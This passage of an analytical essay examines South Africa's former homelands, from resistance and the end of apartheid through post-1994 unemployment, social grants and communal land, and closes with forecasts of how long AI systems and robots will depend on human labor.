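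The state later helped its opponents organize in the homelands. Some of the political prisoners it had banished to settlements such as Sada and Ilinge rebuilt underground networks there. According to Evans, they used sports clubs and education projects as cover for political work with young people. Women hosted meetings, ran safe houses and carried messages and weapons, because officials did not expect them to be involved. New secondary schools also brought together young people who had more education than their parents and little chance of a job.

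By the mid-1980s youth groups, unions, women's associations and residents' committees were challenging homeland governments, especially in Ciskei and Lebowa. In KwaNdebele these groups campaigned in 1986 and 1987 against a plan for independence, and the homeland government used a vigilante group, Mbokodo, against them. Part of the Ndebele royal family also opposed the plan, and KwaNdebele never became independent. Some rural communities also resisted removal. People in the corridor between Ciskei and Transkei had some success, but the Bakwena ba Mogopa in the Transvaal lost their land.

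Repression was harsher and lasted longer in some homelands than in the rest of the country. The South African government paid for homeland armies, and its own military secretly armed and trained vigilantes. After the government legalized the ANC and other banned organizations in 1990, the authorities in Ciskei and Bophuthatswana kept attacking supporters of these groups. In September 1992, Ciskei soldiers fired on a peaceful march at Bhisho, the homeland's capital, killing 29 people and wounding more than 200.

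Employees of the homeland governments did much to bring them down. In the early 1990s teachers and nurses went on strike for the same pay as their colleagues elsewhere in South Africa, and public services almost stopped. Pretoria paid for raises to keep its allies in office, which encouraged more demands. In March 1994 police strikes and a mutiny finally brought down the governments of Bophuthatswana and Ciskei. These workers' jobs gave them leverage, though most people in the homelands had no such jobs. The state had hired many of them to make the homelands look like real countries, and it came to need their labor to keep up that appearance.

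### What homeland leaders could bargain for

Homeland leaders had power because the government needed their consent to present the homelands as self-governing nations. In the 1970s most of these leaders supported, at one time or another, a plan to refuse independence and negotiate together for a share of national power. The plan's leading advocate was Mangosuthu Buthelezi, the chief minister of KwaZulu.

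The group soon fell apart. Kaiser Matanzima of Transkei accepted independence, and Lucas Mangope of Bophuthatswana followed. Both gained the trappings of a head of government, a larger civil service, and more jobs and contracts to hand out, but they had little power over the laws that governed their citizens in the rest of South Africa. In 1975 Matanzima proposed reforms to influx control, and Vorster dismissed them.

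Buthelezi refused independence for KwaZulu and gained more influence than the other homeland leaders. He presented himself to white South Africans and foreign governments as a moderate, and until 1979 he was also on good terms with the ANC. In the 1980s his movement, Inkatha, fought the UDF for control of KwaZulu and Natal. The South African security forces secretly gave Inkatha money, weapons and training. Pretoria supported Buthelezi because he was useful against the ANC, so he often gained leverage in ways that harmed people living under his rule.

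As white rule weakened, several homeland leaders looked for new allies. Soldiers overthrew the governments of Transkei in 1987 and of Ciskei and Venda in 1990. South African troops reversed a coup in Bophuthatswana in 1988. Transkei's new ruler, Bantu Holomisa, sided with the ANC, which had weak networks in the countryside and wanted rural votes. Ciskei's new ruler also sided with the ANC at first but turned against it within a year.

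Buthelezi won his last concession by threatening to keep Inkatha out of the 1994 election. A boycott might have led to more fighting and cast doubt on the result. Days before the vote, a secret deal put KwaZulu's land into the Ingonyama Trust, with the Zulu king as sole trustee, and Inkatha agreed to take part. The deal protected the chiefs' power to allocate land but gave residents no similar protection against the chiefs.

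### Recognition and sanctions

The plan to turn Black South Africans into foreigners depended partly on other governments recognizing the homelands as countries, but none did. The United Nations rejected the policy, and Botswana's president, Seretse Khama, called Bophuthatswana a "child of apartheid".

Evans warns against assuming that other countries were bound to refuse the homelands recognition. For years, British and American leaders would not rule it out, because the homelands looked like a conservative alternative to majority rule. The international anti-apartheid movement and the revolt that began in June 1976 in Soweto, a Black township of Johannesburg, made recognition much harder to defend. People in the homelands contributed through protests against independence and through the scandal over living conditions in Dimbaza. They could do this without having jobs, but they needed journalists,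 churches and foreign activists to take up their cause.

Giliomee reports that South African companies found ways around most trade sanctions, at a cost. Politicsweb's *There was no alternative to negotiations* quotes Barend du Plessis, the finance minister, as recalling that the country could make its own fuel and weapons, but "at very high unit costs". Financial sanctions were harder to evade. Foreign banks refused to renew their loans, and new foreign investment almost stopped. Total investment fell from 26 percent of national output in 1983 to 16 percent in 1991, when 14 percent was needed just to replace worn-out equipment.

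F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, said thirty years later that sanctions had little effect on his decision to negotiate, according to spiked's *FW de Klerk and the destruction of apartheid* (2021). He had a reason to play them down, since he preferred to be remembered as having acted from conviction. Weisberg, in *Weisberg on Fukuyama's South Africa*, thinks sanctions mattered, but mostly not because they cost white people money. He cites a survey in which more than half of white people were willing to support broader political change just to get the country back into international sport.

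### Splits among the rulers

The National Party had kept power partly by keeping Afrikaners united, but they split in the 1980s. After Soweto, P. W. Botha, who led the government from 1978 to 1989, looked for allies against the Black majority. He gave Indian people and those the state classified as "coloured" their own chambers in a new Parliament, which opened in 1984. Eighteen of his party's members of Parliament had already left over the plan. Their new Conservative Party won the support of 40 to 50 percent of Afrikaners over the next ten years. Africans, who still had no vote, were furious, and a revolt spread through the townships from 1984 to 1986.

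By March 1986 even Botha was unsure what his government stood for. He complained to a cabinet committee that ministers had written support for a "unitary South Africa" into his speeches and asked, "what do we mean by that?" That year the Afrikaner Broederbond, a secret society linking the government and the Afrikaner elite, warned its members that excluding Black people from politics now threatened Afrikaner survival.

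Black South Africans helped to cause these divisions, though they did not control them. Botha had offered limited reforms to contain their resistance, but the reforms split his party and the resistance continued.

### Why did apartheid end?

Economic growth had largely stopped by the 1980s, which makes it less likely that growth ended exclusion by making it too expensive, as many liberal historians had expected. Apartheid did leave factories short of skilled workers and customers, but between 1975 and 1991 the economy grew by 1.6 percent a year, while the population grew by about 3 percent. Giliomee blames the slow growth partly on apartheid and partly on expensive oil and weak export markets.

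This explains why employers wanted settled, trained workers, but not why the government gave everyone the vote. The reforms of 1979 and 1986 had given companies much of what they wanted by letting them train and promote Black workers, and had left white people in control of Parliament.

Wood, in *Forging Democracy from Below*, argues that revolt gave the excluded population the power it otherwise lacked. She compares South Africa with El Salvador, where civil war also ended in a negotiated democracy. In both countries, she writes, employers supported undemocratic rule because the state's coercion of workers gave them higher incomes than a free labor market would have. Strikes, boycotts, unrest and sanctions then made that arrangement expensive. The revolt also produced leaders whom the government could not leave out of a settlement. Business leaders began to meet the ANC and pressed the government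 to negotiate.

Wood argues that an agreement was possible because the two sides depended on each other economically. Owners and workers would both earn more once the conflict stopped interrupting production. The wealthy accepted elections in which the opposition could vote, and in return the opposition accepted a market economy and constitutional protection of wealthy people's property.

Wood also notes that employers in a free labor market can use the threat of unemployment to discipline workers. By the late 1980s, unemployment in South Africa was high. If her account is right, the people nobody would hire may have made democracy easier for employers to accept, because companies could give up pass laws and bans on unions without losing all control over their workers. She does not make this argument about the homelands, but it follows from her distinction between coercion and the market.

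Giliomee puts more weight on what Afrikaner leaders believed. The government was not losing a war, and in 1989 the ANC's leaders told their members that the ANC could not significantly expand the armed struggle. Giliomee thinks the National Party could have stayed in power into the next century under Botha or several others. But its leaders had come to believe that a shrinking white minority could not keep apartheid going, and de Klerk chose to negotiate while his position was still strong.

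Wood too thinks the army could have contained the revolt, but not ended it. Mike Louw, a senior intelligence officer, similarly told Giliomee that the situation in the late 1980s was not out of hand anywhere, but that "politically and morally we were losing". Wood and Giliomee disagree mainly about how long white leaders would have tolerated the damage from the revolt, and no evidence can settle what a different president would have done.

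The end of the Cold War helps explain the timing. The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, two months after de Klerk became president, and he announced the legalization of the ANC the following February. He could now tell white voters that the ANC had lost its Soviet backing and would have to respect private property. Politicsweb's *FW de Klerk's Great Leap Forward revisited (II)* similarly argues that changes abroad allowed the government to see reform as something other than surrender. Those changes also weakened the government's position, because Western governments no longer had a reason to protect an anti-communist ally. But the end of the Cold War cannot explain why the cabinet was already at an impasse in 1986.

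De Klerk wanted to share power rather than hand it over, under a constitution that guaranteed white politicians a place in the cabinet and limited what a majority could do. In mid-1992 the ANC broke off talks and, with the unions, began two months of strikes and demonstrations. Giliomee reports that de Klerk feared an economic collapse and returned to the talks without setting conditions. The march at Bhisho in September was part of this campaign. Later that month, de Klerk signed an agreement with the ANC that left Buthelezi out, and by the end of the negotiations he had given up nearly all his demands for power-sharing.

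The revolt and the strikes therefore best explain why limited reform failed. Economic trouble and sanctions made the conflict more expensive for white people, and the end of the Cold War made a settlement look less dangerous. De Klerk's negotiating mistakes then helped turn power-sharing into majority rule.

### Whose pressure was it?

People whose labor nobody wanted put pressure on the government themselves. They moved to towns illegally and fought against independence in KwaNdebele. Unemployed young people and students with poor job prospects led many of the protests that made the townships ungovernable in the 1980s. Wood counts the unemployed among those who forced the transition, and Wood's *An Insurgent Path to Democracy* credits "economically and socially marginalized" people, a broader group than workers.

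But the settlement also depended on workers whom employers still needed. Strikes gave business leaders a direct reason to seek an agreement, and unions kept the opposition going when the government had suppressed other organizations. Wood's argument about interdependence applies best to these workers, because peace with them restores an employer's production, while peace with people he would never hire only ends boycotts, unrest and sanctions.

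The government could have tried to give political rights to settled workers and leave everyone else in the homelands. The Riekert reforms had moved in that direction by favoring people who already had town rights. The main unions and the ANC instead demanded one vote for every adult in a single country. They had practical reasons as well as principles, because many workers had parents, wives or children in the homelands, could lose their jobs and be sent back there, and lived under the same racial laws as the people living there. The state had defined the excluded population by race rather than by usefulness, which gave needed and unwanted people a common cause.

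The failure of the Mpondo revolt also suggests that this connection mattered. The rebels of 1960 faced a confident government during a period of economic growth, and they had little support in the factories and mines. The movements of the 1980s had allies in strong unions and fared much better. But the government they faced was also poorer, more divided and more isolated, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference was due to the workers.

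Pressure from workers and pressure from people without jobs are hard to separate because they came from the same families and often the same organizations. No homeland population fought for the vote without relatives in the workforce, so there is no direct test of what people without jobs could have achieved alone. The evidence suggests that both groups contributed to the victory, with needed workers having the stronger bargaining position and people without jobs making the conflict larger and harder to end. If robots replaced nearly all workers at once, the people they replaced would have no allies with that bargaining position.

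The shared cause extended less to the settlement's economic terms than to its political ones. The settlement gave people in the homelands the vote and their South African citizenship, but it also protected existing property. Most of the land and almost all of the industry stayed where apartheid had put them.

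## Unemployment and cash grants in the former homelands since 1994

*Diagnosing Drivers of Spatial Exclusion* (Lochmann, 2022) cites research which found that about 43 percent of South Africans still lived in the former homelands in 1994, while the main metropolitan areas generated more than half of all jobs. Residents could now vote and choose where to live. The state brought electricity, clinics and schools to many of their villages, and by 2014 hunger there had fallen to about the national level. But most adults in these areas still had no job, and cash grants became the main way the state supported them.

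### Who has work

South Africa's official unemployment rate was 33.7 percent, or 8.6 million people, in the third quarter of 2026, according to SAnews' *Unemployment marginally increases in third quarter* (2026). This rate leaves out most people who want a job but have stopped looking. Adding them and a few smaller groups raises it to 44.0 percent. Among people aged 15 to 34, the official rate was 47.3 percent. Estimates of around 22 percent had alarmed economists in the late 1970s, although definitions of unemployment differed.

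The official rate is especially misleading in the former homelands, where jobs are so scarce and far away that many people give up the search. Kwenda, Ntuli and Mudiriza (2020), in *Former Homeland Areas and Unemployment in South Africa*, quote figures for early 2019 from Limpopo, a province that includes Venda and most of Lebowa, and from the much richer Western Cape. Limpopo's official rate was 18.5 percent, slightly lower than the Western Cape's. With discouraged workers included, Limpopo's rate was 43.1 percent and the Western Cape's was 22.7 percent.

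Kwenda and her coauthors also matched the 2011 census to a map of the old homeland boundaries. Their results are in the first two rows of the table, and Lochmann's figures for 2014 are in the other rows.

| Measure | Former homelands | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment including discouraged workers, 2011 | 61.7% | 37.9% |
| Official unemployment, 2011 | 33.3% | 24.2% |
| Employment rate, 2014 | 25% | 44% to 53%, depending on the type of area |
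| Share of household income from grants, 2014 | 41% | 13% |
| Share from wages, 2014 | 31% | 66% |
| Share from money sent by relatives, 2014 | 16% | 6% |

The 2011 rates are averages across some 13,000 towns, villages and suburbs, so a small village counts as much as a large township. They also leave out the Western Cape, which had no homelands. Even among places within five kilometers of a former boundary, the rates inside and outside the homelands differed by ten percentage points.

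Kwenda and colleagues attribute 84 percent of the overall gap to differences between the residents of each place, such as age, sex, race, education and marital status. Apartheid governments helped create those differences by moving Black people to the homelands, giving them worse schools and drawing the men away to work, so the effect of homeland policy is not limited to the remaining 16 percent.

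In the 1980s it was hard to tell whether employers would hire people from the homelands in a boom, because the pass laws restricted such hiring. The early 2000s are a better test because the laws were gone and the economy grew by about 4 percent a year for a decade. Lochmann finds no systematic improvement in the former homelands' employment rates between the censuses of 2001 and 2011, which suggests that many residents were a surplus population whom employers would not hire even in good times. The evidence is weakened, however, by a recession in 2009, before the second census, and because residents who found work in a city and moved there no longer counted in the homeland figures.

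Lochmann therefore also used a survey that followed the same people from 2008 to 2017. Among people unemployed in a former homeland at the start, those who left were almost three times as likely to have a job as those who stayed. Seven years after moving, close to 60 percent were working, about the same as other people outside the former homelands. The migrants who found work did not earn significantly more than those who found work at home. Some migrants who failed to find a job probably went back, which would make leaving look more successful than it was, but a larger sample gave the same result.

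Many of these people were clearly employable, and Lochmann concludes that the main problem is that they live in places that are thinly settled, badly connected and short of local industry. That is only part of the explanation, because the cities also had millions of unemployed people, and a newcomer who found a job may have taken one that somebody else would have had. Employers could be willing to hire almost any one person from Transkei without having jobs for everyone there.

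The pattern has persisted since the homelands were abolished. At the end of 2025, the Eastern Cape, which contains the former Transkei and Ciskei, had the highest official unemployment of any province. In Dludla's *Joblessness Headache for Rural Provinces* (2026), the country's chief statistician, Risenga Maluleke, says that "Apartheid spatial arrangements do still have an effect in the labour markets".

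### A pension older than the vote

Parliament created a state old-age pension in 1928 for white people and those it classified as coloured. It left out Africans, partly on the assumption that their families in the reserves would look after them. The same family care allowed the mines to pay low wages. By the mid-1940s the state was also paying pensions to old people in the reserves, fifty years before they could vote.

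Jan Smuts's wartime government extended the old-age pension to Africans in 1944, at a much lower rate. The National Party kept the pension after 1948. According to Servaas van der Berg's *South African Social Security under Apartheid and Beyond* (1997), Africans were 60 percent of old-age pensioners in 1958 but received 19 percent of the money, so the average African pensioner got about a sixth of what other pensioners did. From the 1970s homeland governments handled the payments in their own territories, and old people often waited a long time for officials to approve their applications.

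The government began to narrow the gap between African and white pensions in the 1970s by raising African pensions faster, and it paid everyone the same rate from 1993. The timing suggests that its reasons were political. The gap began to narrow while the government was trying to make the homelands look respectable, and it closed while ministers were negotiating with the ANC and knew that African pensioners would soon be voters. Demand for labor cannot explain the change, because employers were not planning to hire pensioners in the homelands.

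Equal pensions changed the finances of rural households. Anne Case and Angus Deaton, in *Large Cash Transfers to the Elderly in South Africa* (1998), calculated that the 1993 pension of R370 a month was about twice the median income per person in African households. A grandmother who had depended on her children's wages could now have the most reliable income in the family.

The grants that followed were smaller and went to other groups. In 1998 the government introduced a child support grant of R100 a month for the caregivers of poor children under seven. It replaced an older grant that had reached few African families. Later governments raised the age limit in stages to 18. Unemployed adults still got nothing unless they had recently been in a formal job and paid into an insurance fund. In 2002 a government committee under Viviene Taylor recommended a basic income of R100 a month for everyone,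 but the cabinet did not adopt it.

Working-age adults without an income first got a grant in 2020, during the pandemic. The Social Relief of Distress grant started at R350 a month and is now R370, the same number of rand as the old-age pension in 1993, when prices were far lower.

### What the grants cost

The government expects to spend just under R290 billion on grants in 2026–27, according to Damons's article for the news agency GroundUp, *Sassa to Spend R290-Billion On Social Grants This Year* (2026). Grants cost 2.8 percent of national output in 2006–07 and 3.6 percent in 2025–26. Over the same two decades, the number of recipients rose from 12 million to about 26 million. Recipients made up about 25 percent of the population in 2006 and make up 41 percent now, according to Damons's *Here's How Many People Receive a Sassa Grant* (2026).

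The number of recipients could more than double at such a modest cost because most of the new grants are small. Since April 2026 the old-age grant has been R2,400 a month and the child support grant R580, according to SAnews' *Social grants to increase* (2026). The relief grant goes to roughly 8 million adults, almost a third of all recipients, but takes only about an eighth of the grant money, or a little under half a percent of the country's output.

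The grants do not support people well. Stats SA's *Poverty Trends in South Africa* (2025) sets the food poverty line, the cost of only enough food, at R777 per person per month in 2023 prices. The relief grant is less than half of that. A household of one pensioner, two unemployed adults and two children would receive R4,300 a month, or R860 each, if everyone got the grant they qualify for. This is slightly above the food line before allowing for three years of price rises, and well below the agency's main poverty line of R1,300.

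The share of people below the R1,300 poverty line nevertheless fell from 57.5 percent in 2006 to 37.9 percent in 2023, when 23.2 million people were still under it. About 10.8 million of them could not afford enough food. Nearly 60 percent of the poor lived in KwaZulu-Natal, the Eastern Cape, North West and Limpopo, which contain most of the former homeland land. By this measure, towns and cities now have more poor people than rural areas, partly because so many people have moved there.

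A 2014 study by Von Fintel, which Lochmann cites, found that grants had substantially reduced hunger and poverty in the former homelands. This is plausible in places where grants bring in more money than wages do. In 1967, by contrast, the homelands budget per resident was about a tenth of the poverty line.

### Health, schooling and work

A household's income rose sharply when a member reached pension age, which gave researchers an unusual chance to study the effects of extra money. In *Grandmothers and Granddaughters* (2003), Esther Duflo used a 1993 national survey to compare children who lived with someone old enough for a pension with children who lived with someone a little too young. Girls living with a woman who received a pension were about 1.2 standard deviations heavier for their height, a very large difference. Duflo found a similar gain in height by comparing younger girls with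 older ones, who had done more of their growing before pensions went up. She found little effect on boys, and none when the pensioner was a man.

Evidence on the child support grant suggests similar but smaller effects. A 2012 assessment by the government and UNICEF compared ten-year-olds whose families had claimed the grant soon after their birth with those whose families had claimed it when they were about six. Girls whose families had claimed early had completed about a quarter of a grade more of school. Parents who apply early may also be better organized in other ways, and the assessment could adjust only for measured differences.

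The effect of grants on work has caused more argument. Marianne Bertrand, Sendhil Mullainathan and Douglas Miller used the same 1993 survey as Duflo in *Public Policy and Extended Families* (2003). They found that working-age adults, especially men, worked less when an older person in their household reached pension age. Many people took this as proof that grants discourage work.

But the survey covered only people living at home at one point in time, so it could miss anyone who had used the money to leave. In *Labor Supply Responses to Large Social Transfers* (2009), Cally Ardington, Anne Case and Victoria Hosegood followed families in a rural part of northern KwaZulu-Natal, much of it former homeland land, and also counted absent members. When someone in the family began to receive a pension, working-age adults became about three percentage points *more* likely to have a job, mainly by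 migrating to find one. The pension paid for the bus fare and the first weeks in town, and the grandmother could look after the children.

But Martin Abel (2019), using a national survey that followed people over several years, again found that adults who lived with a pensioner worked less. Kwenda and colleagues mention research on young people who put off leaving home because a relative's pension supports them there. Both responses are plausible, and which is more common probably depends on job prospects. Timothy Köhler and Haroon Bhorat (2021) estimated that receiving the relief grant raised the likelihood of employment by about three percentage points at first, and that the effect then faded.

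These effects are far too small to explain an expanded unemployment rate of 44 percent. Even if every grant recipient had looked for work as hard as possible, there would still have been far too few jobs.

Ardington's findings also show that much of the old migrant household has survived, with grandmothers still raising children in the countryside while the parents work in town. Under apartheid this unpaid care saved employers money. Now the state pays something toward it, and the money also helps people look for work.

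### A share without a job

James Ferguson, an American anthropologist who had earlier studied migrants' families in Lesotho, based a political argument on these grants in *Give a Man a Fish* (2015). The title reverses the proverb about teaching a man to fish. Ferguson argues that training does little for people in an economy that already has enough workers, and that they need a share of what the economy produces.

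Ferguson observes that people without wages spend much of their time getting money and help from those who have some, by visiting relatives, doing favors and keeping up friendships. He calls this "distributive labor" and objects to treating it as idleness. Most people in any society, including children, the old and the sick, live on income that someone else has earned, so he sees nothing exceptional in depending on others.

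Most of South Africa's wealth comes from its minerals and from what earlier generations built, often under terrible conditions. Ferguson's central claim is that every citizen therefore owns part of that wealth and can claim what he calls a "rightful share". It would be paid like a shareholder's dividend, not as charity or a reward for work, so nobody would have to prove that they were poor, deserving or looking for a job.

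The case for a dividend could also rest on what families in the former homelands contributed. If Harold Wolpe was right about wages, women in the reserves raised and fed generations of miners without pay. Ferguson's argument is broader, since a dividend would also go to people whose relatives had never worked for a mine. He acknowledges a weakness in it, which is that owners of a national inheritance have a reason to keep newcomers out. In South Africa, mobs have repeatedly attacked migrants from other African countries.

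Tania Li, an anthropologist who works mainly on Indonesia, gives a bleaker account in *To Make Live or Let Die?* (2010). She describes rural Asians who lose their land to plantations, mines and dams that need little of their labor. Li thinks many of them will never get the factory jobs that older theories of development expected them to move into, and that their number has little to do with what employers need. She argues that companies have no general interest in keeping them alive, so their survival depends on whether political movements, officials or reformers make it a priority. Where no one does, people usually eat less, fall ill more often and die younger, and hardly anyone notices.

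Li and Ferguson largely agree about the facts but differ in emphasis. Li asks why some governments protect people whose labor is not needed while others neglect them, and Ferguson asks what those people could claim as a right. South Africa supports Li's focus on differences between governments. The state provided huts and rations at Dimbaza when residents had no vote, and later paid pensioners R2,400 a month under a government they could vote out. Demand for their labor had not recovered in between, and the mines that once hired from these districts were closing.

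Ferguson's idea has made less progress in law than the number of grant recipients suggests. The constitution gives everyone who cannot support themselves a right to social assistance, but only as far as the state's resources allow. In practice, old people and caregivers now have a secure claim, but unemployed adults do not. GroundUp's *SRD Grant Extended for Another Year* (2026) reported that the finance minister extended the relief grant in October 2026, but only to March 2028, and did not mention the president's promise earlier that year to make it permanent. The government also plans to tie the grant to training and job placement. Officials still treat it as help for people who are moving into work, although millions of them are unlikely to find jobs.

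The 2026 budget shows how insecure grant income is. GroundUp's *Budget 2026* (2026) reports that in February the Treasury had no estimate of relief grant recipients for the later years of its plan, and without them the total number of grant recipients fell from 26.5 million to 18.1 million. According to the same budget, officials had reviewed about 292,000 grants and canceled 34,600.

### Would lower wages create the jobs?

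Jeremy Seekings and Nicoli Nattrass accept that South Africa needs grants but deny that its unemployed people have to stay unemployed. In *Class, Race, and Inequality in South Africa*, they argue that the government of the 1990s removed the racism from apartheid's economic policy but kept much of the rest, which favored skills, machinery and high wages for those with jobs. Black workers in strong unions and a growing Black middle class gained a great deal, while people without work or connections gained little apart from grants.

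According to Andrew Whiteford and Dirk van Seventer (2000), differences between racial groups accounted for 62 percent of income inequality in 1975 and 33 percent in 1996. Overall inequality stayed among the highest in the world because the gaps within each group had widened.

Seekings and Nattrass want more low-wage factory jobs. One of their main examples is Newcastle, a town in KwaZulu-Natal where apartheid-era subsidies had brought clothing factories close to a homeland workforce. Around 2010 the industry's bargaining council tried to shut factories that paid less than the agreed minimum, and some workers protested against the closures. Unions replied that wages below the minimum kept families poor and undercut clothing workers elsewhere. Both sides had a point, since a woman in Newcastle might prefer a bad job to a child grant alone, while a machinist in Cape Town could lose her job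 to lower-paying factories.

There is some evidence that higher wages reduce employment. When the government set a minimum wage for farmworkers in 2003, Haroon Bhorat, Ravi Kanbur and Benjamin Stanwix (2014) found that pay rose by about 17 percent and employment fell significantly. Lower wages might therefore create some jobs, mostly near towns. They would do less for remote districts, where transport costs deter employers at any wage, and would not bring back a mining industry that has run out of cheap ore.

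Other critics worry that grants leave the lack of jobs in place. Lochmann writes that residents of the former homelands are "essentially compensated" for their lack of access to jobs. The money keeps shops open, but most of the goods come from elsewhere, so it does little to start local production. Erin Torkelson's *Collateral Damages* (2020) describes another weakness. From 2012 to 2018 the state paid a private company to distribute the grants. Because the grants gave poor people a reliable income, businesses in the same group profited by selling them loans and taking the repayments straight from their accounts.

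These criticisms are reasons to do more than pay grants, but few are reasons to stop paying them. A job usually brings more money than a grant, along with the power to strike. Recipients make up 41 percent of the population, and the adults among them can vote, so they are hard for any party to ignore. But about half of recipients are children too young to vote, and unemployed adults have been the slowest to benefit.

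### Chiefs and communal land

Grants reach people directly, but many residents of the former homelands still depend on a chief for land. Most have the right to use a plot but no title deed, and they usually cannot mortgage it. They may need the chief's approval, or a letter from his office, to get a site or prove where they live. Some chiefs charge levies for these services or refuse land to unmarried women.

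Much of this structure comes from apartheid. In 2003 Parliament allowed the tribal authorities set up under the 1951 law to continue as "traditional councils", within largely the same boundaries. The law required 40 percent of each council's members to be elected and a third to be women, but many councils missed the deadlines. A second law, in 2004, would have given the councils wide powers over land. Four rural communities challenged it, and in 2010 the Constitutional Court struck it down because Parliament had used the wrong procedure. More than fifteen years later, no permanent law defines the rights of people on communal land. A temporary act of 1996 protects them, and Parliament has to renew it every year.

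Governments have been slow to fix this, partly because chiefs can influence rural votes and partly because some residents value chiefs as judges and as guardians of land that might otherwise be sold. In KwaZulu-Natal, the trust that received the old homeland's land in 1994 controls about 2.8 million hectares. It began asking residents to replace their existing rights with leases and pay rent for land their families had lived on for generations. The High Court ruled in 2021 that this was unlawful and ordered the trust to refund the rent.

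Residents have the most to lose where the land holds minerals. A large part of the country's platinum lies under the former Bophuthatswana and Lebowa, and chiefs there have signed deals with mining companies in the name of people they did not consult. This resembles what Li describes in Asia, where investors want the land but have little use for the people living on it.

An Australian company wanted to mine titanium from the coastal dunes at Xolobeni in Pondoland, the district of the 1960 revolt. Many residents opposed the mine, and in 2016 gunmen killed one of their leaders, Sikhosiphiso Rhadebe. Two years later the High Court ruled, under the temporary act of 1996, that the minister could not grant a mining right on the community's land without its consent.

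## How long an AI economy would need human labor

South African employers stopped needing many homeland workers but still depended on others, whereas AI systems and robots could reduce the demand for almost everyone's labor. Discussions of how long that would take often confuse three claims: that AI systems cannot operate without people, that people will still be able to earn a wage, and that they can live on that wage. A person can work without earning a living wage, like the woman near the Lebowa border whose employer paid her in tomatoes. People might also keep earning wages in an economy that could run without them.

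### What people do for AI now

AI systems run on chips in data centers, and people do much of the physical work that keeps them running. Miners dig the very pure quartz used to make silicon. Factory workers turn the silicon into wafers and tend the machines that etch circuits into them. Construction crews build the data centers and power plants, and technicians repair whatever breaks. Other people make the parts, drive the trucks and maintain the power lines.

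In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a test for the end of this dependence in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. The test is whether AI systems could keep their machines running and go on making more copies of themselves if every person suddenly died. She calls AI that could do this "self-sufficient". It would need both capable software and robots already in place at the mines, factories and power plants. Cotra thinks AI might be self-sufficient within five years and is more likely than not to be within ten.

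Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, sees a less than 10 percent chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee explain why their estimates differ so much.

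Much of their disagreement is about robots. Lee thinks no robot hand comes close to the human hand, with its many touch sensors and fine control of force. He also expects wear and repair to be a serious problem, since a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor is not worth buying. Six years before the interview, he saw small delivery robots work well on a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon. Their maker has grown a great deal, but the robots are still not everywhere. Cotra thinks software limits robots more than hardware does, so better AI could quickly make existing designs useful.

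They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Thousands of specialists in Taiwan's chip factories know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without them. Lee thinks that if everyone in the industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that chips are scarce and valuable, so companies have good reason to train AI systems on this work. More capable systems could also learn by trial and error. She does not rule out a different route, in which very advanced AI designs tiny self-copying machines more like living cells than robots.

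Lee's delivery robots may be a poor guide to chipmaking, because they earned thin profits and nobody was rushing to build more. He makes a stronger case that machines will do 95 to 99 percent of many jobs and a person will do the rest, because it is often cheaper to bolt a simple robot to the floor and pay someone to bring it parts than to buy a robot that can walk.

If a machine does 99 percent of a job, one person can in principle look after a hundred machines. Distance limits how far one person can be spread, since a mine in Chile needs someone in Chile. Even so, an economy could still need some people to run but have no use for most.

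Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. Lee thinks it would also take tens of millions of people to sustain a society in which an AI system made all the important decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces carried out its instructions. He thinks such a society might be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people would refuse to take part.

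In another 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes the decline of this dependence by asking how much an industry would produce if all its people left. Farming would produce nothing, despite its machinery. An industry reaches "adequacy" when its machines could produce something alone, "parity" when losing the machines would do more damage than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a human partner adds nothing to a good chess program. Cotra expects AI research to pass all three points before mining, chipmaking and power do. Between adequacy and supremacy, people would still be useful, but a strike could no longer stop production completely.

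### Robots in late 2026

Manufacturers shipped close to 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to the market researcher IDC (cited in Sellers 2026, *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*). About 95 percent came from China. Around 70 percent went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and centers that collect training data. The other 30 percent, or about 7,500 robots, went into real work, up from 16 percent in 2025.

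The humanoid robots now in commercial use mostly do one task in one controlled area. One model, Digit, has moved more than 100,000 plastic bins at a warehouse in Georgia, which is a small volume for a large distribution center. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, robots from the company Figure loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in 11 months, or about 270 a day. Tesla started a production line for its Optimus robot in the autumn of 2026, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company would need at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week. The research firm Gartner predicted in January that fewer than 20 companies would use humanoids in regular production in factories and supply chains through 2028.

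Better software could make robots much more useful within months, but companies would then have to build them. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates how long that would take. In its scenario, robots become able to do most manual work and demand for them surges at the end of 2027. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries.

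The scarcest parts of a humanoid robot are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. A basic humanoid needs six of one type and four of another, and current production is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 very large factories, which would need roughly 40,000 workers to build and then 40,000 to 120,000 to run.

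Suppose that AI depends on 30 million people and that each robot can replace one of them. Factories making 10 million robots a year would take three years to replace them all, and factories making 3 million a year would take ten. If each robot lasted only five years, the slower factories would never replace everyone, because at most 15 million robots would be in use at once. This is why Lee's question about repair matters. Robots that worked day and night could each replace more than one person, which would shorten these times.

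### Working for an AI system

AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a much faster change. In the version where governments and companies keep racing, the United States and China set up special economic zones with few regulations in mid-2028, and AI plans new factories there. People who have lost their jobs move to the zones for "eye-popping salaries". The most advanced AI system directs every detail of their construction work through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of that year, the zones are making a million robots a month.

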